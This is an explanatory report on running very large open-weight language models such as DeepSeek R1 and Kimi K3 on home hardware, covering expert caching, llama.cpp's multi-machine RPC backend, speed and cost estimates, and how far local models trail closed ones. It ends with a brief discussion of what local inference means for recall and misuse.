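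Before the tests, Bartlett published a prediction that the gain would be 1.1 to 1.3 times. The tuned run was added after the first results were in, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the others, but its three timings hardly differ. Owners of other cards reported gains of 1.4 to 1.8 times, and one found that a badly sized cache cut the speed from 42 to 23.5 tokens a second.

R1 would probably gain less from the cache. With the always-used weights on a 24 GB card, perhaps 12 GB is free, enough for about 1,400 of the 14,848 routed experts in the 131 GB file. If the router chose evenly, the cache would hold the right expert about one time in ten. It would hold the right one more often if the same experts were used repeatedly during a conversation.

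### Using several machines

A user whose computer has too little memory can also use another computer's memory. Radoslav Gerganov wrote llama.cpp's RPC backend for this, and the project merged it on 14 May 2024. RPC (remote procedure call) means running an operation on another computer as though it were local. Each extra machine, or worker, runs a small program called `rpc-server` that makes its processors available over the network. The main machine treats them like additional graphics cards. The first instructions, in llama.cpp (2024), already allowed for mixed hardware, such as a PC with an NVIDIA card working with a Mac.

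According to its current documentation, llama.cpp by default divides the weights and the record of the conversation among all the processors in proportion to their available memory. If one machine has 96 GB available and another has 32 GB, the first gets three quarters of the model. The user can set other proportions, which makes sense if the machine with less memory is much faster.

A token still has to go through the layers in order, so the machines work in turn. Suppose two desktops that read RAM at 90 GB/s each hold half of the 131 GB file. The first reads about 7 GB for a token, which takes about 78 milliseconds, and sends the result to the second. The second takes about another 78 milliseconds while the first waits. The total is about 157 milliseconds, or 6.4 tokens a second, which is the same ceiling as for a single desktop with enough RAM for the whole file.

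The second machine increases speed only if its memory replaces slower memory or storage. If half of the selected experts come from a drive at 7 GB/s, fetching them takes nearly 0.3 seconds per token. The second machine can read them from its RAM in about 0.02 seconds. Workers with graphics cards also help, by moving weights from RAM into faster VRAM.

Splitting a model across several machines can be only slightly faster than running it on a single well-configured one. In spring 2025, one llama.cpp user tried both with Llama 4 Scout, a 108-billion-parameter MoE model from Meta. Spreading the layers over three RPC machines gave roughly 10 or 11 tokens a second. Expert offloading on one computer with a 12 GB RTX 4070 gave 8.9, and the user preferred it because it needed no network.

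Clusters make more sense for models that don't fit on a single machine. AMD's *Clustering Two Ryzen™ AI Halos with RPC* explains how to run GLM 4.7, a 358-billion-parameter model, on two small computers with 128 GB of memory each. The 4-bit file is 205 GB. AMD doesn't say how fast the model runs, but it has about 32 billion active parameters, so generating a token requires reading about 18 GB. Each machine reads memory at 256 GB/s, so the limit is 14 tokens a second. AMD suggests four of these computers for models with around a trillion parameters. The extra machines would make room for a larger model but wouldn't make GLM 4.7 faster.

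### What crosses the network

Very little data passes between the machines while R1 generates text. For each token, one machine sends the next one 7,168 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 29 kilobytes. Gigabit Ethernet carries 125 megabytes a second, so this takes 0.23 milliseconds, compared with the 157 milliseconds the two desktops take to read weights. A prompt of 4,096 tokens adds up to 117 MB, which takes about a second to send.

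To load the model, the main machine reads the file and sends each worker its share. Sending all 131 GB over gigabit Ethernet would take at least 17 minutes, and at first the program had to send the weights again every time it started. Since a change on 28 March 2025, the main machine first sends a hash of each large tensor, a short fingerprint calculated from its data (llama.cpp, 2025). If the worker finds a tensor with that fingerprint in its disk cache, it loads that copy instead of receiving the tensor over the network. The user has to turn the cache on when starting the worker, as AMD's guide does.

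By late 2026, the RPC backend also supported RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets network cards move data directly between two machines' memories with little work by the operating systems. This shortens the delay of each message, but it saves little time when the machines divide a model by layers, because each token then needs only one message per boundary. RDMA would help more if the machines shared the work inside every layer. They could then work at the same time, but they would have to exchange results dozens of times per token.

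All the machines also need the same build of llama.cpp. According to llama-cpp-ex, a package for using llama.cpp from the Elixir programming language, a recent update renumbered the operations that the main machine can request. A worker running an older build still accepted the connection but then carried out the wrong operations.

### Security

The documentation describes the RPC backend as a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and warns users never to run the server on an open network. *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025) added a similar warning to the project's security policy. The worker accepts large amounts of data and instructions from another computer, and a mistake in checking them can let an attacker interfere with the program.

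Rapid7's *CVE-2026-86317* describes one such mistake, in versions up to 0.4.0. The server mishandled malformed tensor descriptions, so anyone who could reach it over the network could trigger an internal check that stops the program. Someone had reported the problem on GitHub, but the report closed automatically after a period of inactivity. The setup in AMD's guide lets the worker accept connections through any of its network interfaces, so anyone who uses it should make sure that only the machines in the cluster can reach the worker's port.

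## How close did this bring frontier-class models to consumer hardware?

In the weeks after R1's release, most people who ran it at close to its original precision used servers rather than desktops. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* describes a $6,000 design by Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face. It had two AMD EPYC server processors, 24 memory modules of 32 GB each and no graphics card. The 768 GB of RAM cost about $3,400, or $4.40 per gigabyte, and could hold R1 at 8 bits per weight. llama.cpp generated 6 to 8 tokens a second on this machine.

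Carrigan used so many modules because each one has its own channel to a processor. If a channel moves 8 bytes 4.8 billion times a second, 24 channels supply 922 GB/s, about ten times the bandwidth of an ordinary desktop's RAM. At 37 GB per token, that allows at most 25 tokens a second, and the machine reached only a quarter to a third of that speed, probably partly because each processor has direct access to only half of the memory and must fetch the rest through the other processor.

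Cheaper machines were slower or used smaller files. *How To Run Deepseek R1 671b Fully Locally*, a forum post by yogthos, describes a $2,000 EPYC server running a 4-bit version of R1. In *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?*, Geerling tested a file of about 400 GB on a 192-core server. Ubergarm's computer was the closest to a home PC, and it ran DeepSeek V3-0324, which is as large as R1. The last column of the table gives the time needed to write 20,000 tokens.

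| Machine | Precision | Price | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC processors, 768 GB RAM | 8 bits | $6,000 | 6 to 8 | 42 to 56 minutes |
| EPYC server | 4 bits | $2,000 | 3 to 4 | 83 to 111 minutes |
| 192-core AmpereOne, 512 GB RAM | about 4 to 5 bits | not stated | just over 4 | about 80 minutes |
| PC with an RTX 3090 Ti (six experts per layer, not eight) | just over 2 bits | not stated | 9.4 | 35 minutes |

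ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* reports about 1.4 tokens a second on a powerful two-processor server, with R1 stored at 16 bits per weight. DeepSeek had released the model at about 8 bits per weight, so the extra precision doubled the amount of data the server had to read without adding information.

Macs with a lot of memory are an alternative to servers because their main and graphics processors share one pool of fast memory. In November 2025, Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software MLX, ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. The model, a 658 GB file at its original precision, ran at 15 tokens a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). One of these Macs could hold R1 at 4 bits.

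### What low speed costs

Four tokens a second is close to reading speed, so it would be tolerable if the model wrote only its answer, but a reasoning model writes its reasoning first. According to the research group Epoch AI, such models can average 20,000 tokens per output. If the final answer takes up 500 of those, the owner of the $6,000 server, which generates 7 tokens a second, waits 46 minutes for the answer to begin and about another minute for it to finish.

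Agent work is slower still. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Kimi K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens over 83 turns for each task in a set of long office assignments, compared with 42,000 tokens for its predecessor, K2.6. At 7 tokens a second, 120,000 tokens take almost five hours, not counting the time the model needs to read documents and tool results.

### The leading open models outgrew the desktop

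The smallest files that Unsloth made for the leading open models grew much faster than home computers' memory did.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size as released | Smallest Unsloth file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 720 GB | 131 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 1,090 GB | 245 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 600 GB | 240 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 594 GB |

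Kimi K2 was near the limit of what a desktop could hold. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* gives an expected speed of about 5 tokens a second with a 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of RAM. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* lists a slightly smaller file, although Moonshot had released that model at a much lower precision, which left less to remove through quantization.

K3 is well beyond that limit. Unsloth recommends 610 GB of memory for the smallest file. It suggests either a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB or an NVIDIA DGX Station, a workstation built for AI. Unsloth demonstrated the 1-bit version running "locally" at 36 tokens a second on four of NVIDIA's B200 data-center processors.

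Carrigan's server from January 2025 does have enough RAM. It could run R1 with no further compression, but it would have to run K3 at about 2 bits per weight or less. K3 might be no slower than R1 at that size. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, which take up at least 22 GB at the 1.70-bit average of the smallest (1-bit) file, compared with 37 GB for R1 at 8 bits. However, compressing K3 that far lowers its accuracy.

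Others have made K3 smaller. *Kimi-K3-REAP55-IQ1_M-GGUF* describes an experimental version that keeps only 400 of the 896 routed experts in each layer and takes up 319 GiB (343 GB). qtum offers a 330 GB file that keeps all the experts, and reports that it matches the original's 94.5% on HumanEval, an old set of 164 short programming problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 85% to 79.5%. The file averages 0.94 bits per weight, well below the 1.56 of the IQ1_S format it is named after, and qtum has not yet explained how the file works. Both versions are still too large for nearly all desktops.

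Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger than K3, but no larger open model has followed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release on 5 November. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which also lists a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a smaller European model from October.

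Home computers changed much less. *The Hardware Stood Still* notes that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. RAM prices also rose sharply in late 2025, as AI data centers competed for memory chips. At Carrigan's price of $4.40 per gigabyte, 610 GB would cost about $2,700, but that is a poor guide to later prices.

### Small models caught up with R1

R1's level of ability now requires less hardware. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two are roughly equal.

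At 4.5 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 20 GB and fits on a single RTX 4090. It has only 3 billion active parameters, so it reads about 1.7 GB of weights per token, and even a desktop's RAM could support up to 53 tokens a second. Bartlett reached 55.7 tokens a second with a newer Qwen model of the same size on an old desktop with a 12 GB card. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer would take six minutes. The small model probably knows fewer facts than R1, just as the small distilled models did, and an average over many benchmarks can hide this.

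The same source helps measure how far such a model trails the frontier. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, ten months before the Qwen model, scores 147.3. The ten-month gap agrees with Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that the best open models able to run on one gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

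Epoch counted only models of up to about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. It assumed 4-bit weights and a conversation of 8,000 tokens, both held in the card's memory. Expert offloading would allow larger models and shorten the lag somewhat. But Epoch warns that developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag longer in ordinary use. The estimate is more than a year old, so the lag may have changed since.

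Models between these sizes may now suit home use best. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The model scores 320 on the site's Progress Index, another combined score, compared with 318 for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model and 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader among large open models. At 4.5 bits per weight, the 180-billion-parameter model would take up about 101 GB and read 3.4 GB of weights per token. A desktop with 128 GB of RAM could therefore hold it and generate at most 27 tokens a second, and adding a graphics card could raise that limit.

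### Running a very large model from disk

Another way to fit a large model on a small computer is to leave nearly all of it on the drive. Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this way on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory in *DeepInfer-Mac*. Li counts 748.5 billion parameters in the model, while Artificial Analysis counts 552 billion. The difference is probably the model's Engram tables, which store parameters for short sequences of tokens. The tables take up 114.4 GiB in Li's version, which is the space 196.5 billion parameters would need at 5 bits each.

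Li's compressed model takes up 338 GiB on the drive. About 7.6 GiB of frequently used weights stay in memory, along with a 4.5 GiB cache of recently used experts. In each of the 40 layers, the router selects 6 of 384 routed experts, and the program loads any uncached ones from the drive. Memory use peaked at 16.7 GiB in the samples Li took.

The program uses MLX, not llama.cpp, and avoids some of the problems of memory mapping. It stores each expert as one continuous block and reads it directly into memory that the GPU can use. It also predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them early. In a controlled test, prediction raised the speed by 21%, from 0.92 to 1.11 tokens a second, and increased the amount of data read by 5%.

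Complete requests were slower, at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. Even with prompts of 22 to 27 tokens, the first token took 27 to 65 seconds to appear. A prompt of 3,764 tokens took 309 seconds. At these speeds, writing 20,000 tokens would take 8 to 26 hours. Li compressed the experts to between 2 and 4 bits and didn't establish how much ability the model lost. The experiment shows that a laptop can run a model of this size, but few people would want to use it this way.

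### Distance from the best closed models

By the middle of 2026, the best open model was close to the best closed ones. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. The gap depended on the kind of work. In Unsloth's listed scores, K3 matched Fable 5 on command-line tasks, with 88.3% against 88.0%, but trailed on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, with 58.3% against 66.1%.

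Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also started out close to the best closed models. Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. The index seems to have changed since July, because newer models scored lower than older ones, so the two months' scores aren't comparable. By 4 December, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). For comparison, 13 points separated K3 from DeepSeek V4 Pro in July.

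The gap depends on who released a model last, so a single date can be misleading. Epoch AI found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this was slightly longer than in October 2025.

These comparisons use uncompressed models, and K3 needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory in that form. Someone at home has to choose between a heavily compressed version, which nobody seems to have tested on these indexes, and a smaller model that is further behind.

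### What home use means for control of AI

A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor requests, close accounts, change the model or withdraw it. It can do none of this with weights on someone else's disk. llama.cpp needs no internet connection once the user has the file. Removing the original download from the internet doesn't affect existing copies, so a developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

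Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) treats the same lack of outside control as a benefit. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building Māori-language speech models under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. He also writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

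The concern about recall depends on what these models can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the strongest open model for cyber work, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. It has 753 billion parameters and would take up about 147 GB if Unsloth's R1 recipe worked equally well on it, so some home computers could run it. Its speed would still limit what a person could do with it. If a cyberattack took as many tokens as K3's office tasks, it would take almost seven hours at 5 tokens a second, and between two and seven days at DeepInfer-Mac's speeds. Heavy compression also makes failed tool calls more likely.

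Someone with money can avoid these limits by renting processors to run the same open weights at full speed, though the rental company could notice or refuse. Home inference therefore matters most for misuse when someone wants to avoid every outside company. For that person, a small model writing 50 tokens a second may be more useful than a very large one writing less than one. How far models that fit on a consumer GPU lag behind the frontier is thus at least as relevant to this concern as the size of the largest model anyone has run on a laptop.

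For ordinary use, renting is usually the better deal. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X* puts the cost of R1 on AMD's data-center processors at $1.10 per million tokens, at 50 tokens a second for each user. At that price, the $6,000 that Carrigan's server cost would buy about 5.5 billion tokens. The server would need 25 years to produce that many, running nonstop at 7 tokens a second, and its owner would also have to pay for electricity. The rental price assumes that about five users share each processor, so someone who rented one for a single conversation would pay more per token.

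R1's usefulness was also limited. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay for closed models to do. That gives people more reason to run these models privately, for example on medical or legal documents that they can't send to another company. People with such documents may accept a wait of an hour.

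Independent researchers want the weights so they can examine and change a model's internal workings, which a chat service doesn't allow. Many such experiments need only short outputs, so low speed matters less. Compression is a bigger problem, because a finding about a 1-bit copy of K3 may not hold for the original.
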